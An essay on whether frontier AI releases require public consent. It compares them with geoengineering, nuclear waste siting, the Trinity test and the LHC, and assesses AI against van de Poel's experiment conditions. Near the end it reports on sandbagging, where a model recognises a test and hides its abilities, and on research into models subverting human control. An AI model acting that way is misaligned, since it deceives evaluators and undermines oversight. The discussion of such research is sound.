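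Harvard's Keutsch Group planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021 as part of SCoPEx, a geoengineering project. The group's eventual aim was to release a small amount of material in the stratosphere and study how it behaved, but this first flight would have released nothing. The group wanted to test its equipment's steering, power and communications, and pointed out that there were perhaps 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019 alone.

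The Saami are the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-western Russia. In the Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, Saami representatives and several Swedish environmental groups objected that geoengineering risked catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. A month later, according to the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the 2021 flight. The Harvard team agreed to wait for a public consultation that included Indigenous people. It never flew the experiment, and the project ended in March 2024.

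The Saami objected to what the balloon flight was for. A balloon carrying no particles is about as dangerous as a weather balloon, so they would have had very little to complain about if the only purpose of consent were to protect people from physical harm. But by the time a dangerous version was ready, the scientists might have been too committed to listen. This is close to Hansson's complaint that people are asked too late. However, a small community may have helped to stop research whose results could have mattered to billions of people, who weren't asked about stopping it either.

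### Indigenous peoples and nuclear waste

The Saami could appeal to the established principle of "free, prior and informed consent", which appears repeatedly in the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The declaration forbids governments to relocate Indigenous peoples, or to store hazardous materials on their land, without this consent. For other projects, such as mines and dams, it requires only that governments consult them in good faith in order to obtain consent, and lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. According to ECO Magazine's *AGU Publishes Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research Report*, the American Geophysical Union now tells climate researchers to secure free, prior and informed consent from any Indigenous peoples likely to be affected, and to include other affected groups in discussions.

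Free, prior and informed consent by an Indigenous people is a more genuine form of collective consent than a public consultation, because the people gives it through its own institutions and can refuse. An individual member may still be outvoted. The principle suits a people with its own land and a history of governments taking that land, but chatbot users have no council to speak for them. It also would not solve the veto problem for a global risk, because any one of roughly 5,000 Indigenous peoples could refuse.

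Governments have also learned to ask towns before burying nuclear waste near them. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site it would study. Nevada formally objected in 2002, Congress overrode it, and the Obama administration later abandoned the project. In Finland, a municipality can veto a repository. The council of Eurajoki, which already had nuclear power stations, voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept one, and parliament approved it the following year. In 2012 a US federal commission recommended that the United States also look for willing communities.

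Somebody has to decide who counts as the community. In January 2013 two borough councils in Cumbria, in north-west England, voted to continue looking for a radioactive waste site there. The county council, which represented the same residents and others, voted to stop, and the search ended. The residents of a single borough probably had more at stake than those at the other end of the county, but lorries carrying the waste could also pass through villages outside that borough.

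Consent-based siting of nuclear waste works because the waste can go somewhere else if a town refuses. Towns can also be offered jobs and money to accept it. A release of frontier AI has no alternative site, and Eurajoki's town council can't protect its residents from an AI catastrophe by refusing the release. But the waste already exists and has to go somewhere, whereas nobody has to release the next AI model.

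### People who are outvoted

Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, thinks it is wrong to call something informed consent if it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". C2G's *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?* answers a similar objection by arguing that no political process that aims to bind people can include a right to opt out. Someone who voted for the losing party still has to pay the taxes the winner sets. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) also rejects the claim that solar geoengineering is incompatible with democracy.

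Hansson is right that a vote isn't informed consent, but a decision can still be legitimate without it, as his opponents argue. So if a parliament approved a release, Yampolskiy could still truthfully say that people hadn't consented, but his complaint would be much weaker. Thompson (2026) argues in *Engineering our Planet* that because no community can opt out of solar geoengineering, communities need a say in what scientists study, who controls it and which uses are considered at all.

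A majority may also sacrifice a minority. Van de Poel wants additional safeguards against this, including a fair distribution of risks and benefits, protection for vulnerable people and a right to withdraw. An AI catastrophe would kill the majority too, which gives voters a reason for caution that they lack when they vote to flood a valley where other people live. But the risk worth accepting depends on a voter's age. In the earlier calculation, a 70-year-old who would gain ten years from AI should accept a risk of up to 40%, while a 20-year-old should accept no more than about 14%. An elderly electorate could therefore vote for a 25% risk that its young people had good reason to refuse, and children couldn't vote at all.

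Morrow and colleagues would say that even a legitimate government can't violate basic rights. Whether that rules out approving frontier AI depends on whether imposing a large risk of death violates a basic right. Democracies have conscripted young men and sent them into battles where far more than 10% died, and most people think this was sometimes justified. But those governments usually claimed to be averting a disaster. If Jonas was right that progress is optional, a vote to risk people's lives for faster progress would be much harder to defend.

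The most serious difficulty with a national vote on AI is that most of the people at risk live in other countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and they can't waive the duties that American companies owe to a farmer in Bangladesh. They can vote to stop those companies from releasing a product, because that may deprive the farmer of a benefit but doesn't endanger her, and she had no right to the product. A national vote therefore has more authority to forbid a risky release than to permit one.

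Defenders of the companies will answer that if Americans stop, Chinese companies will carry on, and the farmer will be no safer. This could well be true, and it is a reason to seek an international agreement. Morrow and colleagues faced the same problem with geoengineering, because they didn't think China was democratic in the relevant sense, so its government's signature wouldn't show that its people agreed. But they were reluctant to call an institution legitimate if it lacked the consent of at least the larger and less illegitimate non-democratic states, because so many of the world's people live in them.

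### Signatures and opinion polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that it can be built safely and kept under control. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* objects that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

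The two conditions are separate, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. This makes the Statement one of the few prominent demands about AI that treat public approval as more than a means to safety. The Statement also makes refusal the default, as in medicine, where a patient who says nothing hasn't agreed. But it doesn't specify whether 51% would be enough for "buy-in", whether the public means Americans or everyone, or who would do the counting. The signatures can't settle these questions, because a petition counts only the people who agree with it.

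Opinion polls count both sides. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. Several independent American polls in autumn 2026 also found a good deal of alarm:

- Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said this in a poll by AP-NORC.
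- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a POLITICO poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

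How well a poll measures approval of AI development depends on its questions. People who think AI *could* destroy humanity may put the chance at one in two or one in a million, and people who are concerned about human survival may still want the next model released. The questions about speed are more useful because they are about what should happen, though an answer of "too fast" leaves open what speed would be acceptable. Opinion is also less uniform than the headline figures suggest. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

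These polls make it hard to claim that Americans have tacitly approved the companies' current pace. They don't show what people would decide after spending two and a half days with experts, as the Canadians did, and their results don't bind anyone.

### Referendums and citizens' assemblies

In Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, the South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley argues that the public is entitled to a say in how AI is governed and that "we need to put it to the vote". He admits that he has no idea what question would be on the ballot.

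The result of a vote on AI development can depend on which options are on the ballot and how the votes are counted. Suppose 40% of voters want the current pace, 35% want slower development and 25% want to stop. If the ballot offers all three and the option with the most votes wins, development continues at the current pace, although 60% of voters wanted it to slow down or stop. If the ballot offers only the current pace or a complete stop, many of those who want slower development may reluctantly vote for the current pace. Asking voters to rank the options would help, but somebody must still choose the options. Companies also release new models every few months, so voters would have to approve a general policy long before they knew what it would allow.

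A citizens' assembly is better than a referendum at working out the options. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution. Voters agreed to change it in a 2018 referendum, which gave the result its authority and, together with the assembly's deliberation, made it more convincing than either process would have alone.

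Organisers can also choose an assembly from the whole world. In 2021 a group of organisations recruited about 100 people by lottery to discuss the climate crisis before the UN summit in Glasgow. A similar assembly on AI would include about four Americans, and about a quarter of its members would never have used the internet. Some members would be much like the farmer, which is what Martin and Schinzinger wanted from a proxy group. The US Congress has nobody like her, but it can stop an American company, while the assembly could only write a report.

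In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot to follow. Like the Australian working party, they asked how to proceed but did not ask whether to proceed.

### Bills in Congress and the Manchester Compact

Members of Congress have proposed three major measures to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

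If the government does nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff, a company can go ahead under a power to block but has to wait under an approval rule. An approval rule is therefore closer to consent, although permission would come from an official judging whether the model was dangerous, not from a member of the public deciding whether the benefits were worth the risk.

The official's authority would still come from voters, through Congress and the Commerce Department. Buchanan and Keohane worry that such chains of delegation can become so long that officials stop responding to the public. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would partly address this for bystanders by making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which none of the purely release-based rules could do. Even a perfect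 American law, however, would have no authority from the 96% of people who live outside the United States.

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a wider agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could bind the governments with the most power over frontier AI. The independent checks are much like those Bengio asked for in Berlin.

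As proposed, though, the Compact would set principles for governments and include no process for approving a particular release. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more than 400 million people, aren't members of the G20. The Compact also wouldn't meet Morrow and colleagues' standard unless outsiders could check whether governments were complying and penalise those that weren't.

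## Whether the charge condemns every new technology

The public didn't vote on the printing press either. Aaronson made a similar point in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post he wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. He was responding to people who asked who had given the company the right to unleash language models on the world. He replied that one could just as well ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash printing, electric power, cars, radio and the internet, with all the upheaval those caused.

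His reply can be set out in steps:

1. If it is always wrong to expose people to a new technology without their informed consent, then it was wrong to introduce printing, electricity, cars and the internet.
2. It wasn't wrong to introduce them.
3. So it isn't always wrong to expose people to a new technology without their informed consent.
4. So lack of consent can't be what is wrong with AI.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A stranger doesn't need a man's consent to photograph him in a busy street, but if she took his blood without consent, the lack of consent would be what made it wrong. So the critic needs to find something about AI that makes consent matter, as putting a needle in someone's arm does.

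Step 2 is also less secure than it looks, because the list contains only successes. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Some workers who made the additive died the following year, and public health experts warned against it, but the companies kept selling it, and lead from exhaust fumes damaged children's brains for decades. Nobody had asked the children or their parents, and few people would now call the sale of leaded petrol permissible. A defender who says it was wrong because of the harm, not the missing consent, has to judge each technology by its risks and can't excuse AI just by pointing to electricity.

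### What might set AI apart

The obvious difference between AI and earlier technologies is the size of the possible harm. Aaronson pointed out that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed none of them. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached at least 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Cars kill about 1.2 million people a year, so for cars alone that would be 12 deaths a year. Families have since sued OpenAI over several suicides, so AI may be near that threshold or past it. But the critics mainly worry that AI could one day kill everyone, which cars and toasters could not do.

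Irreversibility distinguishes AI less clearly from earlier technologies. Nobody could uninvent printing, and cities that rebuilt their streets for cars can't easily change them back. Extinction is irreversible in a stronger sense, since nobody would be left to correct the mistake, but that is part of why the harm would be so large.

AI is also not the first technology that people can't opt out of. A pedestrian in 1910 had to share the street with cars, and a peasant who couldn't read might still die in a religious war that printed pamphlets had helped to start.

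AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. Most American farms still had no electricity in 1935, more than fifty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, while ChatGPT reached a hundred million users in about two months. Speed matters only if a product is harmful, because people then have less time to notice problems and fix them.

The makers' own warnings are more unusual. Amodei has said that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity, while Johannes Gutenberg gave his customers no such warning about printing. Someone who fires what he believes is a loaded gun into a crowd acts wrongly even if the gun turns out to be empty. But if only people who believe in a danger are to blame for it, a company can avoid blame by never looking for dangers. A fair rule would also have to blame companies that should have looked.

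AI differs from printing and electricity, then, because it carries a credible risk of a disaster that nobody would survive to correct. Fast deployment makes this risk harder to manage, and developers have less excuse for taking it given the warnings. Physicists have had to consider a similar risk at least twice.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Some physicists worried that the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse, and if that released enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. In their report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that very hot air would always radiate away more energy than the reactions supplied. They deliberately exaggerated the danger where they lacked data. Even then, as Inside Science's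 *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains, only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce the necessary temperatures.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent notes that the three physicists mentioned in their report a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They also lacked good experimental data. Kent nevertheless thinks that they fairly definitively refuted the danger, but they gave no figure for the risk, and he can't see how anyone could derive one from their work.

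In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, about this figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

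If Bethe was right, the test put nobody at risk of a burning atmosphere, so there was no such risk to consent to. Compton's conduct is harder to defend. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", yet by his own figure he was taking that risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone came to an expected 7,000 deaths.

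### What cosmic rays showed about the collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together, prompted a similar worry before it started up in 2008. Some people feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

In reply, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, argued that the same experiment had already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than the collider can produce. About 10<sup>17</sup> collisions would occur in each of the two main detectors over its working life. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least as much energy have struck it, equivalent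 to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The Sun, which is much larger, has been through the equivalent of about a billion, and both it and the Earth still exist.

The comparison isn't exact, because cosmic rays hit a stationary target. Anything they create flies on at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas something created in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that electrically charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun despite their speed. Uncharged ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser, and those stars have survived. They concluded that the collider posed no conceivable danger. Four of the five worked for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, but an independent panel had reached the same conclusion in 2003.

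CERN didn't ask the world for permission, and it doesn't seem to have wronged anyone. If consent works by waiving the duty not to endanger people, it isn't needed when there is no real danger, just as a woman doesn't need her neighbours' consent to boil a kettle. So good evidence that a risk is negligible can remove the need to ask, but confidence alone is not enough, because the people at risk have no way to check it.

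An earlier machine shows how easily scientists can confuse the two. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, its defenders also argued from cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop such machines in court, describes how they reasoned from the survival of the Moon. According to Kent, one team calculated upper limits on the risk under various assumptions, and wrote that a limit of roughly one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after he criticised it, but he understood that the US government had by then authorised the experiments, partly on the strength of the original paper. The team also had theoretical arguments that they considered sufficient, so the machine may well have been safe, even though the public had heard a bad argument for its safety.

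Even a good argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe follows is then one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC review, once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>.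 A figure that small mostly means that the physics leaves no room for disaster if the physicists have understood it correctly. The LHC's defenders had several independent arguments, which helps because all of them would have to fail together.

AI developers have no evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray evidence for the safety of particle colliders. Superintelligent machines have never occurred in nature, so there is no record of the Earth surviving them. The nearest natural precedent is probably the arrival of human beings, which harmed many other species.

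### How small a risk has to be

In Häggström's example, a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of a fatal accident needs no one's consent. He reckons that crossing a street is more likely than that to start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and recalls the wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 that helped to start the First World War. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is a harder case, because with eight billion people alive it means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

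Other people have proposed limits that differ enormously.

| Who | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2%, in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions | 160 million |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million, for the atomic bomb | 24,000 |
| Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar* | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Kent | About 10<sup>−15</sup> a year | One every 125,000 years |

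Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, starts from the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on how likely species-threatening AI could be and still be safely ignored. Kent's limit, based on existing policy on radiation hazards, is 10<sup>−15</sup>, even if we tolerate a good deal of risk and place no value on future generations. That may be too strict to use. If every safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, it would take about five independent arguments to bring the chance that all of them fail down to that limit.

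Aaronson's Faust parameter is narrower than Häggström's discussion of it suggests. It is the risk he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it "might be as high as 0.02". His estimate of the actual danger is separate, though it turned out to be close. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gives about a 2% chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. He favours going ahead with extreme caution. Someone who accepts his figures might do the same, but the figures only establish what risk Aaronson would take for himself.

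A critic can answer the objection from printing and electricity without choosing between these limits, since those technologies fall within all of them, at least for extinction, and a 10% risk exceeds them all. Price considers the worry that his principle would prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed a big enough disaster. He replies that this is a reasonable point about tiny probabilities, but that the ones experts give for AI are very far from tiny. The critic also has to accept that if developers could show the risk was as remote as the collider's, the farmer would have no complaint about catastrophe, even if nobody had asked her.

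It also matters who estimates the risk. Price recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's engineers put the risk of catastrophic failure at about one in 100. Its managers, who had a launch schedule to keep, were aiming for one in 100,000.

### How small risks add up

A risk limit set for one release can be far too high for a series of them. If each release independently carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 50% at the 35th release. Keeping the total risk across 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting each release to a chance of about 1 in 1,700.

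Some physicists overlooked this. A second team that studied the Long Island collider found that the risk over its ten-year life was below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, and added that the machine would therefore be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this limit allows a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed in that time. If the real risk were as high as the limit, the probability would be about 63%.

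The total risk depends a good deal on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that current methods of building AI are fatally flawed, and that the first release would show whether they are. If humanity survived that release, the other 34 would be safe, and the total risk would stay at 2%. The real risk is probably somewhere between these two cases. People do learn something from each safe release, but not much about a later model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

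### Patients who might have been saved

Stopping AI would also be a decision made for other people, including some whose lives AI might have saved. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, he writes, and building superintelligence is more like "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

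In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If people care only about expected years of life, they should accept a risk of up to 97% that superintelligence kills them. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. In his models where people can wait for AI to become safer, some delay is often best, typically months or a few years.

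One reader pointed out online that the same arithmetic would justify a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find that monstrous. A comment on the LessWrong page for *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. The surgery analogy seems to help Häggström more than Bostrom, since a surgeon would go to prison for operating on a whole ward without asking, even if it raised the patients' average life expectancy.

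Research ethics rules out the argument from future patients. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the search for knowledge never takes precedence over the rights and interests of the people in a study. A doctor may not infect an unwilling man, even to cure thousands of people who are gravely ill.

That answer explains why researchers may not use people, but nobody is using the farmer, so it doesn't directly settle how much danger she may face for the sake of the sick. A ban would also keep the sick from help they might otherwise get. If a company has a drug that would save a dying woman and the government forbids her to take it, she can fairly ask why. The usual reply, that the drug might harm her, is weak if she is dying anyway. For AI, the better reply is that her treatment would endanger everyone else. Even then, the government would owe her an effort to find a safer way to get the cure.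 Bostrom allows that less advanced AI might produce effective treatments for ageing, in which case it could make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence.

Refusing a technology can also endanger people. Aaronson's example is the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that activists who thought they were protecting the public made reactors slow and expensive to build, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause climate change. He probably blames the activists too much, since reactors also went over budget for other reasons. But if he is even partly right, people who breathed the smoke from coal-fired power stations bore a risk they hadn't consented to either. A critic therefore has to compare the danger of building AI with the danger of not building it.

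### Losing the right to refuse

Some people may have less right to refuse than others. Critics of solar geoengineering insist that nobody should use it without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) reply in *Earned Consent* that consent isn't absolute, and that others can override a refusal by those mainly responsible for the emissions that made the intervention necessary.

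A country that has caused much of the warming, and then forbids a poorer one to protect itself, is in a weak moral position. But people who cause a problem usually keep the right to refuse some remedies. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian must pay for her treatment, but the hospital can't take his kidney for her without his consent. Countries also include children, who have emitted very little.

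Under this argument, most Indigenous peoples would keep their right to refuse, since they have contributed little to climate change. Hands Off Mother Earth's *HOME manifesto* (2025), a campaign document against geoengineering, asks governments to respect these peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent. It also calls for an international agreement to ban the use of solar geoengineering and outdoor experiments with it. The two demands can conflict, because the ban would stop a people on a sinking island from trying the technology even if they consented to it.

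This argument does little to help AI companies. Advanced AI is supposed to cure diseases that mostly aren't anybody's fault, so hardly anyone has lost the right to refuse it by causing them. Companies sometimes say that powerful AI is also necessary to defend against other people's powerful AI. In that case, the developers have done the most to create the problem, and the farmer has not contributed to it.

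### If one company stops

A company can admit all this and still say that stopping would be pointless because its competitors would carry on. Häggström thinks this belief helps explain the race, and quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". Many of the founders also believed it was important for them to be first. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. At most one of these companies can be right that it is the safest. Häggström insists that explaining the behaviour doesn't excuse it.

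Research ethics doesn't accept the excuse either. None of the codes lets a researcher skip consent because a rival would skip it too, and under the Nuremberg Code each researcher has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other laboratories had the same tools, and somebody else might well have done it within a few years, but a Chinese court still sent him to prison. The excuse would also be easy to abuse, because if every company may proceed on the grounds that the others will, none of them has to stop.

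People who join a race for a good reason may stay in it after the reason disappears. The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had no bomb, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project. Almost everyone else stayed, and the Trinity test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

The argument from competition is stronger when one company's withdrawal would increase the risk. Suppose that the total risk is 20% and would rise to 21% if the most careful company dropped out. The company would then save 80 million expected lives by staying. But if its departure would slow the race and cut the risk to 19%, it would save as many by leaving. The company may not be the best judge of which is true, since it earns money only if it stays. And even if it is right to stay because it is more careful than its rivals, the public still hasn't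 consented to the race.

Point 10 of the Nuremberg Code requires the scientist in charge of an experiment to be ready to end it. No AI company can end the experiment of AI development, only its own part in it. A government can stop every company on its territory, and several governments together could stop them all, so governments take on much of the duty that the Code gives to the scientist.

Defenders usually answer that China wouldn't stop. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. Whether this is enough depends on what both governments believe. If both think the race is likely to end in disaster for everyone, neither gains by winning it, and each would rather stop as long as it can verify that the other has stopped too. If one thinks the danger is small and the prize large, it will be tempted to carry on in secret, and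 an agreement would need inspections that it can't evade. A company can't arrange any of this alone, but it can publicly commit to stopping if its rivals do, which should be easy to promise if competition is really its only reason for continuing.

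## Frontier AI measured against conditions for responsible experiments

The duty to stop is one of many duties in the research codes that apply regardless of consent. Van de Poel examined which of these duties could carry over from medicine to new technology, and arrived at sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment. An AI company can't get everyone's consent, but it could meet most of these conditions.

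### From three codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel started from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made standard in bioethics. Three of them, respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice, closely match the three principles of the Belmont Report. The fourth is non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, which the Belmont Report had treated as part of beneficence.

He read the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki and the criteria that the Common Rule gives to ethics committees, and labelled each article with the principle behind it. If one principle left part of an article unexplained, he added another. The principles explained almost everything. The main exceptions were two duties that make a particular person responsible, such as the Nuremberg Code's rule that each researcher must check the quality of the consent. He didn't label anything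 in the Nuremberg Code as justice, probably because the judges were thinking about atrocities and not about who benefits from research.

He then grouped articles with similar requirements and considered whether each group still made sense for a technology with no single experimenter. He kept some rules almost unchanged. The Nuremberg Code allows an experiment only if researchers can't get the knowledge any other way, and van de Poel's first condition applies this to introducing a technology. He loosened others. Point 5 of the Code forbids experiments that people have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, but nobody can rule out unknown harms, so he asks only that risks be contained as far as reasonably possible. He also dropped the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can weigh them without knowing roughly how large they are.

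Three conditions come from writers who favoured trial and error. Gradual scaling is based on Popper's small-scale reforms, and flexibility on Collingridge's control dilemma. Resilience, the ability to cope with dangers that nobody foresaw, comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

One omission matters for AI. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to publish their results, but none of the sixteen conditions does.

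Van de Poel warns against using his conditions as a checklist. Each holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to argue about them. The verdicts below are therefore rough.

| Principle | Condition | Frontier AI, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | Partly met | Companies test models first, but could learn more before release |
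| | 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly met | Outside evaluators work inside two companies, on the companies' terms |
| | 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly met | Companies have withdrawn and delayed models, but by choice |
| | 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Unmet | Models under test have broken into other organisations' systems |
| | 5. Deliberate scaling up | Partly met | Abilities grow in steps, but each step can reach millions of people quickly |
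| | 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Partly met | Companies can replace a model, but firms and schools now depend on AI |
| | 7. No loss of resilience | Partly met | People can still do most tasks without AI, but many rely on the same few models |
| Beneficence | 8. Reasonable to expect social benefits | Met | AI already helps people with research and everyday work |
| | 9. Clear responsibilities | Unmet | Nobody has the job of stopping the experiment as a whole |
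| Respect for autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed | Partly met | Companies publish warnings but withhold much of the evidence |
| | 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Unmet | No such body has approved the releases |
| | 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Unmet | Users have a customer's influence, and bystanders have none |
| | 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly met | Users can leave, but bystanders can't |
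| Justice | 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects | Partly met | Protections for children came late |
| | 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Unmet | Everyone shares the catastrophic risk, but not the profits |
| | 16. Reversible harm, or else compensation | Partly met | Courts can award money for ordinary harms, but not after extinction |

Many of the "partly met" verdicts combine a fairly good record on ordinary harms with a poor one on catastrophic risk. For instance, a company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people, but it may be unable to withdraw an AI that has taken control.

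### Testing a model that may know it is being tested

Condition 1 requires companies to learn what they can before exposing the public. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's testing framework, in which testers rated each model's dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. Whether OpenAI could release the model depended on the worst of the four ratings. Other companies had similar schemes.

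Häggström accepts that no model released under these schemes had caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this to the models not yet being capable enough to seriously test the schemes. A more capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers could then trust the results only if they already knew that the model wasn't deceiving them, which is part of what they wanted to find out. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because a compound's effect on the liver doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

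When Häggström wrote in August 2025, OpenAI was studying sandbagging but not testing for it under its framework. It has since invited Apollo Research to investigate a related problem. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

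### Evaluators inside the companies

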